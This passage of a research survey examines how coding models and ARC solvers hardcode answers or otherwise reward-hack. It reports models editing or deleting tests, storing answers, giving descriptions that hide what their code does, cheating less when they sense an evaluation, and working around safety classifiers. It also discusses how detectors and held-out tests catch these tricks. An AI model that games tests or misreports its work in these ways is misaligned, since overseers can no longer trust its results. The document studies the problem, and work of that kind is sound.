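SOAR can learn from failed programs through hindsight relabelling, because a program that fails one task may solve another. Suppose the model answers the mirror task with a program that rotates the grid a quarter turn. SOAR can run that program on the task's inputs and replace the original outputs with the rotated grids. The result is a valid rotation task that the program solves, and the model can train on both.

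Relabelling doesn't change the demonstration pairs for `lookup`, because the program returns the original outputs for the two example inputs. The model then trains on an example with the mirror pairs as the question and a table of answers as the solution. If that makes the model more likely to write tables, the next round of search will produce more of them.

SOAR selects its training data in a way that can favour hardcoded programs. From each public training task, it takes up to 50 programs, half of them the most accurate and half the least accurate, for variety. The ranking also counts results on the test inputs, whose answers are available for these tasks. On a task with three demonstration pairs and one test input, a program that stores the three demonstration outputs gets three of the four grids right. If the model has found no program that gets all four right, the hardcoded one will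 be among the most accurate.

SOAR later trains on the evaluation tasks too, without using their test answers. For the more accurate half of the selection, it uses the vote instead, giving each group of programs places in proportion to its weight. In the example with five pairs, the three hardcoded programs would get 61% of these places under the appendix formula (1,003 out of 1,643) and 11% if SOAR used the main-text weights (3 out of 27). SOAR also prefers shorter programs among equally accurate ones, which should exclude some long hardcoded tables when a short rule fits the pairs equally well.

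Pourcel and colleagues suggest filtering out programs whose source code contains their output grids. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, describes an attempt to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 in which about 5–20% of the programs had hardcoded outputs. The team kept the hardcoded programs it identified out of its training data but only reduced their weight in the vote, because some of them gave the right answer.

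## How often do language models write hardcoded solutions?

Trelis estimated a rate of 5–20% for one ARC solver. The other measured rates come from coding benchmarks, where a model can often read the tests, run them and revise its program until they pass.

### Why visible tests favour stored answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many language models to code. The model writes many programs, software runs them against tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. A program that looks up answers in a table can pass the same tests as one that applies a rule, so training reinforces both.

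The proportion of passing programs that are hardcoded depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at an easy problem, a model writes 800 correct programs and 20 hardcoded ones that pass, so 2.4% of the successes are hardcoded. On a hard problem, the model might write only 10 correct programs, but storing the answers is no harder. If it still writes 20 hardcoded programs that pass, they make up two thirds of the successes, and training mostly teaches the model to store answers.

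The problem is older than language models. Automated program repair software edits faulty code until it passes a set of tests, but the patch may then fail independent tests. *EvilGenie* recounts that GenProg, an early repair system, was supposed to sort a list but returned an empty one, which passed because the test checked only that the output was in order.

Language models can also learn hardcoding from examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on MBPP problems with sample solutions hardcoded to pass the one test shown in the prompt. On new problems, the trained model wrote programs that passed the visible test but failed the two hidden ones. Before training, it had not done this even when prompted to.

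The same experiment tested a remedy, which was to train the model with prompts asking for code that "should only work on the provided test case". The model then hardcoded less when given ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was hardcoded. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples. Instructions unrelated to hardcoding, such as a request to avoid C#, worked much less well.

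Wichers and colleagues' results support the concern that SOAR may learn to write tables by training on its own hardcoded programs. The size of the effect in SOAR is uncertain, because at least half of the examples in their hacking datasets were hardcoded, probably a larger share than in SOAR's training data.

School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, covers a wider range of tricks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of short writing and coding tasks whose prompts state a flawed measure of success. Each of its 1,073 entries includes a response that exploits the measure, and 973 also include an honest one. Taylor and colleagues elicited the exploits deliberately, so the share of exploits in the dataset doesn't measure how often models hack unprompted.

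Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on this dataset also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced these answers, but the models still exploited flawed measures of success. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the added sentence described malice, not the exploit. Wichers and colleagues' prompts did describe the exploit and made it less common.

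### Problems with an honest solution

*EvilGenie* measures how often coding agents hack when most of the problems can be solved honestly. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent gets ten minutes in a directory that contains the problem statement, a solution file to fill in, test cases with answers, and a script that runs the tests. The agent can read, edit or delete any of these files.

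The benchmark measures hacking automatically in three ways. First, it hides 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, from the agent and flags any program that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Second, a language model judge reads the problem and the final program. Third, software detects changes to the test files. For three commercial agents, the benchmark used five judges instead of one, and human reviewers examined all 27 cases that any of these measures flagged. The reviewers also spot-checked some unflagged programs.

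Of the benchmark's problems, 145 have sound tests. The table shows how many of them ended in each outcome:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest, but wrong | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Hardcoded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Modified test file | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted test file | 0 | 0 | 5 |

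Codex therefore hardcoded answers on 0.7% of these problems and Claude Code on 2.1%. Gemini deleted test files only after its program had passed, probably because training had taught it to clean up its own files. The deletions did not affect its score.

Claude Code's rate depends on how one classifies its 30 heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. One of them searches exhaustively when the input is small and returns 0 when it is large, because 0 is often right. This makes it partly hardcoded, like `patched`. If all 30 were like it, the rate would be 22.8% instead of 2.1%.

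The other nine problems have faulty tests, which reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. In one problem, the program must find a pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, every pair (A, 1) is valid, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the expected answer. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two.

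*EvilGenie* also compares ten models in a single open-source harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. This comparison uses GPT-5 as the only judge and does not use held-out tests. On problems with sound tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked far more than the others. Rates fell with each successive Anthropic reasoning model, reaching 0% for Sonnet 4.5, but the ten models together showed no significant trend over time. Stronger models can solve more of these problems without hacking, so they may still hack on harder ones.

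Not every hardcoded program raises a score. Two of Claude Code's three hardcoded programs stored only some of the answers and failed the visible tests. If *EvilGenie* had scored programs on the visible tests alone, hardcoding would have raised Claude Code's and Codex's scores by one problem each out of 145, or 0.7 percentage points. Claude Code's heuristic solutions would have added six problems.

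### Why held-out tests added little

*EvilGenie* reports that held-out tests improved detection only slightly over the judge. This is partly because these tests flag only programs that pass every visible test, so they missed the two hardcoded programs from Claude Code that failed some. A judge can recognise stored answers whether or not the program passes.

Heuristic solutions are also hard to catch because the held-out tests are a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones, so a shortcut that works on one group often works on the other. A program that is right on 95% of the suite's cases has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten held-out tests, while a pure lookup table would almost certainly fail. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test.

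Held-out tests also flag honest mistakes. Over all 154 problems, the three agents wrote 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one:

| Reason | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Algorithm too slow | 3 |
| Missed edge case | 1 |

A reviewer still has to read a flagged program to determine whether it is hardcoded. Requiring two failed held-out tests would have avoided flagging the four programs that were not hardcoded, since each failed only one, but it could miss a hardcoded program that also contains a partly working algorithm.

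The judges made few errors on the problems with sound tests. GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made none, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program because it contained an adjustable parameter. The whole comparison had only 12 confirmed cases, too few to tell which of the better judges is best. The reviewers also didn't read every unflagged program, so the count could leave out hacks that the judges missed.

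The judge's advantage may not hold for encoded answers like those in `packed`, which held-out tests expose as easily as plain ones. Held-out tests are also better for correcting a score than for counting every attempt to hack. On the problems with sound tests, no program with hardcoded answers passed all the held-out tests.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing coding problems so that a correct program would fail. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers but include a test that passes only if the function returns `False` for 7. A model can pass by adding a line that returns `False` for 7. Zhong and colleagues instruct models to follow the task description over the tests, so they count every pass as cheating.

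ImpossibleBench includes two altered versions each of 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real open-source projects. One version changes a single expected output, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The benchmark excludes any SWE-bench task where the original fix or the unchanged code passed the altered tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed output, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

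These figures include cheats other than hardcoding. Models also edited the tests, changed how Python compares two values, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return a different answer each time. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the successful cheats by method. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, including hardcoding. On the tasks with one changed output, OpenAI's models mostly hardcoded answers for the tested cases, so hardcoding probably accounts for more than half of GPT-5's 76%.

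The instructions had a large effect on cheating rates. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a lenient prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The 2.9% figure above comes from the strictest prompt, so it is not a typical rate for LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, a more lenient prompt made less difference, raising GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

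Zhong and colleagues tried several other changes on SWE-bench:

- Letting the model submit again after a failure raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.
- Letting it stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

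Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to understand a complicated codebase even to find a shortcut. The result is compatible with the idea that difficulty encourages hardcoding, because the altered tasks have no honest solution that difficulty could make harder to find than a shortcut.

In the full-tools version of *ImpossibleBench*'s LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On *EvilGenie*'s only nine faulty problems, GPT-5 hardcoded answers in four programs (44%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in three (33%). *EvilGenie* suggests that models are more willing to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. *ImpossibleBench*'s strict prompt may also help explain the difference.

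### How detector errors affect the rates

Researchers usually need an automatic detector to estimate the rate of hardcoding across thousands of programs, since people can't read them all. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to find the cheats in their collection, and the models caught 86–89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. They missed one in which an agent had given an outdated setting priority over its replacement, as the altered test required. The agent explained this as "backward compatibility", and the detector accepted the explanation.

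Quan and colleagues tested how well six language models detect hacks in 5,021 responses from six datasets. About half of the responses were hacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% correctly and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest responses. GPT-5 Nano classified 75.3% correctly and wrongly flagged 35.3%.

Those error rates matter a lot when hacking is rare. If 20 of 1,000 programs are hardcoded, a detector that wrongly flags 2.2% of honest programs will flag about 22 of the other 980. Even if it also catches all 20 hardcoded programs, more than half of its flags will be wrong, and the apparent rate of hardcoding will be 4.2% instead of 2%. With GPT-5 Nano's error rate, there would be about 346 false flags. Rates as low as those in *EvilGenie* are therefore unreliable unless a person checks the flagged programs.

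Accuracy also varied with the type of hack. The five models that completed all six datasets scored between 79% and 92% on the category that includes hardcoding, edited tests and copied answer keys. The four strongest of these models scored 98–100% on programs that rewrote their own scoring code.

On MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long sessions in which agents use tools, the four strongest models were 10.7–15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 25–28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that tool use may not be the cause, because these datasets differ from the others in several ways, including length and the mix of hacks.

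Training a detector doesn't reliably fix this. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. They measured how often the detector scored a random hack higher than a random honest response. This rate rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on a set of coding and literary hacks, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. A detector that works well on one benchmark may therefore miscount hardcoded programs on another.

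### Current models

Developers publish some rates in system cards, which describe the tests run on a model before release. *EvilGenie* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports results on coding tasks prone to hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered Anthropic's classifier 14% of the time. Both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. *EvilGenie* notes that the card does not make clear whether the percentages are of all programs or only of those that passed the visible tests.

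More recent Anthropic cards use coding tasks with no honest solution, as *ImpossibleBench* does. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the figures for that model and Claude Opus 4.6. The website All Things How reports the figures for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Hacking rate | Rate with an instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
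| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 hacked as often as Opus 4.6 by default but responded much more to the instruction. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. All six figures are multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts each. In that case, the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be three attempts.

The newest figures are for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested it on an unfinished benchmark of environments that invite cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, mostly in two environments, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. peralice called the results "very tentative". The rates cover all kinds of shortcuts, so the share that involved hardcoding is unknown.

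peralice added a line to one environment stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's cheats for errors by the graders. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference hid what the code actually did. On a separate task about making a program faster, it did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailored its optimisations to the test cases.

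A low rate of hardcoding in a test may partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that the card contains little information about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

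### Temptation and ordinary use

The highest of these rates come from settings designed to elicit cheating. *ImpossibleBench* and the impossible tasks in Anthropic's cards can be passed only by cheating, and peralice's environments contain deliberate opportunities to cheat. *EvilGenie* also makes hacking easy by leaving the test answers accessible, but most of its problems can be solved honestly. *EvilGenie* predicts that hacking currently has only a small effect on ordinary benchmark scores.

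Some evidence comes from tasks that evaluators designed to measure ability. *EvilGenie* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts (2.3%) at METR's software and research tasks. This rate also covers all kinds of reward hacking, not only hardcoding. Trelis's figure for ARC also comes from an attempt to solve the tasks, but it counts programs that a solver generated during its search, most of which the solver would never submit.

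Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives one figure from actual use. Monitoring inside the company found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure doesn't include hardcoded answers. It also can't be compared with the per-task rates above, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one programming task.

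## What does a comparison with unseen tasks show?

Stored answers raise a system's score only on tasks whose answers its developers could obtain. An evaluator can therefore compare the system's score on published tasks with its score on tasks the developers could not see. If much of the public score comes from stored answers, the score on the hidden tasks should be lower.

Each measured score m is the sum of g, the share of tasks the system truly solves, and i, the inflation. The gap between the two scores is therefore

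m(public) − m(hidden) = [g(public) − g(hidden)] + [i(public) − i(hidden)].

The gap between the public and hidden scores equals the amount by which the public score is inflated only if the two sets are equally hard and the hidden score isn't inflated too. Luck also affects both scores.

### ARC Prize's calibration in 2024

ARC Prize made this comparison in June 2024, when it opened a leaderboard for systems that use commercial language models. The leaderboard measured performance on the 400 public evaluation tasks, and the foundation used 100 new semi-private tasks to check the results. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives both scores for five systems:

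| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

icecuber won the first ARC competition, in 2020, with a program that searches through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many Python programs for each task and then chose the most promising. The other three are language models that ARC Prize tested with little prompt engineering.

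### Are the gaps larger than chance?

A set of 100 tasks may happen to contain unusually many or unusually few that suit a particular system. The standard error of the gap measures how much it typically varies for this reason. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tasks, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For icecuber, this gives

√[0.39 × 0.61/400 + 0.17 × 0.83/100] ≈ 0.045,

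or 4.5 percentage points, so the gap of 22 points is about 4.9 standard errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives

√[0.21 × 0.79/400 + 0.14 × 0.86/100] ≈ 0.040,

so the gap of 7 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as icecuber's less than once in 10,000 comparisons, but one as large as Claude's about once in twelve. The gaps for GPT-4o and Gemini are 1.5 and 1.4 standard errors, and Greenblatt's is 0.2 in the other direction. Another common formula, which pools the two scores before computing the standard error, gives 4.1 for icecuber and 1.6 for Claude.

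Both formulas assume that each system attempted every task and either solved it or did not, and that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool. Gemini's 4.5% can't be a whole number of tasks out of 100, so it must include partial credit or an average over several runs. Either would make the true standard error smaller, if anything. The assumption of a common pool is more doubtful, because ARC's public set was written first and its difficulty was not matched to that of the later sets. A gap of 4.9 standard errors is too large to be luck, but its cause can't be determined from its size.

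All three language models scored lower on the semi-private tasks. Their lower scores are not independent evidence, because the models attempted the same 100 tasks and an unusually hard set would have lowered all three scores.

The small size of the semi-private set is the main limit on precision. It accounts for about 70% of the variance in icecuber's gap. Even with unlimited public tasks, the standard error would only fall from 4.5 points to 3.8.

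By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2024) had both scores for three more systems:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA(BARC) + MIT | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 | 0.7 |

The gap for MARA(BARC) + MIT, a joint entry, is probably more than luck. But the evidence is weaker than for icecuber, because with eight systems there is about a 5% chance that at least one would show a gap this large by luck alone. MARA(BARC) + MIT also had the highest public score of the eight, although Berman's system did better on the hidden tasks.

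### Explanations for a gap

ARC Prize listed four possible reasons why scores were higher on the public tasks: the small number of tasks, contamination of the language models, solutions that overfit the public examples, and an easier public set. Stored answers are one form of overfitting. Another is a DSL whose operations suit the public tasks better than new ones. Apart from luck, the explanations differ in which systems they affect:

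| Explanation | Systems that should score lower on hidden tasks |
|---|---|
| Harder hidden tasks | All systems, and people |
| Contamination | Models trained on the public tasks or their solutions |
| A DSL fitted to the public tasks | Solvers that use that DSL |
| Stored answers | Solvers that contain those answers |

Contamination is a plausible cause of the language models' lower scores on unseen tasks. ARC Prize points out that many of these models were trained on data from GitHub, a code-sharing site that holds the public answers and programs from past contests. But the scores would also be lower if the unseen tasks were harder, and the 2024 figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

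icecuber's program searches a hand-written library and does not use a language model, so contamination can't explain the largest gap. Hardcoding could, in principle. The 22 points correspond to 88 of the 400 public tasks, so the program would need correct stored answers for about 88 tasks that its search could not solve. ARC Prize did not suggest this. A library whose operations happen to suit the public tasks could produce the same gap without storing a single grid.

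Icecuber's program scored about half its public score on both hidden sets. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the 100 private tasks as the winning entry of 2020, and it later solved 17% of the 100 semi-private tasks.

### What Greenblatt's result rules out

Greenblatt's system scored one point higher on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. If the semi-private tasks had been 22 points harder for every system, its score would have fallen to about 20%. Allowing for chance (1.96 standard errors either way), the true gap is between about 12 points in favour of the semi-private tasks and 10 points in favour of the public ones.

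icecuber's gap is 23 points larger than Greenblatt's. If luck affected the two gaps independently, the standard error of this difference would be 7.1 points, so the difference is 3.2 standard errors. The true figure is probably higher, because both systems ran on the same tasks and would tend to have good or bad luck together. Most of icecuber's gap must therefore come from something that did not affect Greenblatt's system in the same way.

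The result also limits how much contamination could have raised Greenblatt's score. GPT-4o may have trained on the public answers, but if it had relied on them heavily, the score would have dropped on the semi-private tasks. Contamination could still have added several points. It could have added more if the semi-private tasks happened to be easier for this method, which would have hidden the drop, but no other system's score suggests this.

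Two explanations for icecuber's gap remain. Its operations may fit the public tasks too closely, or the semi-private tasks may be harder for this kind of search but not for a language model that writes Python. One way to tell would be to run a search with a second library of similar size, written by someone who had never seen the public tasks. The gap should be the same if the semi-private tasks are harder for search, and smaller if icecuber's operations fit the public tasks too closely.

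A gap therefore reflects all kinds of overfitting plus any difference in difficulty, so it does not prove that a program is hardcoded. Individual programs can also be hardcoded when the gap is zero. Programs in SOAR's output that store only demonstration outputs usually fail on the test input in both sets, so they do not change the gap.

### How a hidden set wears out

Repeated use of a hidden set can inflate its scores too. Suppose an entrant submits 20 versions of a solver. All of them solve the same 30 of 100 hidden tasks, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of another 20, so every version should score 40% on average. If their results on those 20 tasks are independent, the best version will score about 44%. It contains no stored answers and is no better than the other 19, so the extra four points will disappear on new tasks.

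Chollet and colleagues' estimate of about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks is rough. ARC Prize counted 17,789 entries in the 2024 competition alone, although some may have crashed or run out of time and received no score. Most teams saw only their own scores and the leaderboard, but they could still learn from each other's methods, including what others had found by trial and error.

The semi-private set also becomes less reliable as companies are exposed to its tasks. A commercial model's provider receives the test inputs but not the correct outputs, which a person can easily work out. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version. At that rate, one person could answer 100 tasks in 50 minutes, and the provider could then train a model on the answers.

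ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the data, and it turns off web search during tests so that tasks do not leak onto the web. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Because public tasks are more exposed, it tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

If leakage inflates the hidden score by 10 points and nothing else changes, the gap between the public and hidden scores shrinks by 10 points. The gap also shrinks if newer systems overfit the public tasks less, or if both scores approach 100%. A narrowing gap is therefore a reason to investigate, and finding out which explanation is right requires new tasks.

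Some overfitting affects both sets equally and leaves no gap between their scores. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model generates ARC-like tasks, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. This could produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most of the rules that appear in either set. The hidden tasks would then resemble ones the model had trained on, even if none had leaked. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or by design. They cite Gemini's use of ARC's colour names as evidence.

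Such a model isn't hardcoded in the sense of storing answers, since it can solve new tasks of the same kind. It would keep its score on new tasks from the same range but might lose it on tasks unlike any it has practised, so whether the score is inflated depends on which unseen tasks are used for the comparison.

### Matched sets in ARC-AGI-2

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tried to make the evaluation sets equally difficult. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs. They then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point. They did not match the public training set, so a comparison between training tasks and hidden tasks still can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of overfitting.

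They also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could solve, and revised the selection until no such pairs remained. Otherwise a solver could have stored a program for a public task and used it to solve a hidden task with the same rule.

Two sets of tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for every solver. Search programs do well on tasks with short solutions in their own DSL, and one set may contain more of these than another. Chollet and colleagues tried to make such tasks rarer in ARC-AGI-2, because the 2020 entrants had jointly solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, mostly by variants of brute-force search. icecuber's program scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 fell from 53% to 3%. These drops don't show that the earlier scores were inflated, since the newer tasks are much harder.

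*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a newer search program that uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three private scores of 2025, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. This compares a public score with scores on hidden tasks, and icecuber's history is a reason for caution with a solver of this type. Case and Danger also entered a combination of AlexNot and the 2025 winner, NVARC. The combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard, but that doesn't show what AlexNot alone would have scored on the hidden tasks.

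The technology news site Aigazine reports that Poetiq, which builds harnesses for commercial models, scored 61% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 54% on the semi-private ones. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of this 7-point gap is 6.4 points, so the gap is only 1.1 standard errors. At scores near 50%, a gap between the two sets must be about 13 points to equal two standard errors.

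The two Poetiq scores may not come from the same system. Aigazine describes a combination of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, while Chollet and colleagues describe the version they verified at 54% as a harness for Gemini 3 Pro. If the system behind the public score also used GPT-5.1, that could explain part of the gap.

Poetiq's analysis found that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, says contamination is the likely cause. On ARC-AGI-1, however, the hidden tasks are also harder, which would contribute to the drop. A drop on ARC-AGI-2 would be better evidence of contamination, because people find its sets equally hard.

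Scores on Kaggle's running "public" leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-2 contest are easy to misread. Anyone can see them, but they come from semi-private tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on this leaderboard for agents that write and test programs without internet access. Published answers can't account for that score, because the tasks are hidden.

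The final results, on the private set, were just as high. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that four teams passed 85%. Most of the repeated testing in these contests is on the semi-private set. The 2025 competition alone had 15,154 entries, about 50% more than the roughly 10,000 scores on the old private set that had worried Chollet and colleagues.

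### Different sets in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* says that the designers deliberately made the hidden environments unlike the public ones, with different mechanics, so that practice on public games or imitations of them would help less. This makes overfitting to the format easier to expose, but the gap between public and hidden scores no longer measures how much overfitting inflated the public score. A system that hasn't overfitted can still score lower on the hidden games because they are harder or less familiar.

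ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how hard the public games are. In the April 2026 paper, it describes them as easier for both people and AI. In its current testing policy, it says that they are harder than the semi-private games and that it expects semi-private scores to be higher. The foundation takes this into account when deciding how closely the two scores must agree before it accepts a result.

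OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the few systems with scores on both sets, fits the earlier account. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The 5.6-point gap is hard to interpret because there are only 25 public and 55 semi-private games. If the system scored either 0 or 100% on every game, the gap's standard error would be 7.7 points. Partial scores make the error smaller, but we can't calculate by how much from the two averages alone.

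In an early trial, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Neither game was among the three the researchers were given, so the harness helped with one new game and not with another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that harnesses built for known games do not transfer to unseen ones, but it is weaker evidence of overfitting than a drop from known games to new ones would be.

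A comparison must use the same harness on the public and semi-private sets, because the harness can change scores a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. Comparing a public score from the second harness with a semi-private score from the first could show a gap of about 37 points even without overfitting.

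Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, 88 points above the model's semi-private score. But without Schema it scored only 13.33% on the public games, so 82 of the 88 points are the difference between two scores on the same games. That difference may include both a real improvement and some fitting to the public games.

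Selective reruns also bias the Schema score upward. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, used a higher reasoning setting to repeat those that scored below 80, and kept the better result for each. Some of the repeated games would have improved by luck.

Schema's scores are self-reported, like most scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize runs semi-private tests for that leaderboard only on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the ARC-AGI-3 entries have no score on hidden tasks to compare with.

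*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games. The models were not told the benchmark's name or the games' identifiers, to make it harder for them to recall published material. The paper acknowledges that a model could still recognise a game from its appearance or its responses to moves. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games were public, so their training data could have included material about the games. The paper therefore presents its highest scores as evidence about the public set only.

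## What do newly generated examples of the same task show?

An evaluator can check whether a single program is hardcoded by running it on fresh examples, which are new input-output pairs that follow the same rule. `mirror` handles any new grid, while `lookup` fails on nearly all of them. A gap between a system's public and hidden scores doesn't show which of its programs are hardcoded.

Testing on new examples of the same task is different from a comparison with unseen tasks. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, contrasts generalising to new examples from a familiar distribution with doing well on tasks that are entirely new to a model, and argues that evaluators of generative AI should look for the latter. Fresh examples of the mirror task show only whether one program mirrors grids, not whether its author could work out a new rule.

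### How ARC-GEN makes an example

The evaluator needs the correct output for each new input. A generator can supply it because it contains the rule. Here is a simple generator for the mirror task:

```python
from random import randint

def generate(grid=None, size=3):
    if grid is None:
        grid = [[randint(0, 9) for _ in range(size)]
                for _ in range(size)]
    return grid, [row[::-1] for row in grid]
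```

The generator returns a random 3 by 3 grid and its mirror image when called without arguments. Given the first input of the mirror task, it reproduces the first demonstration pair.

ARC-GEN, Moffitt's generator, has a function of this kind for each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In task 543a7ed5, the input shows three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a 15 by 15 cyan background. In the output, each rectangle has a green border one cell wide, and any holes are yellow.

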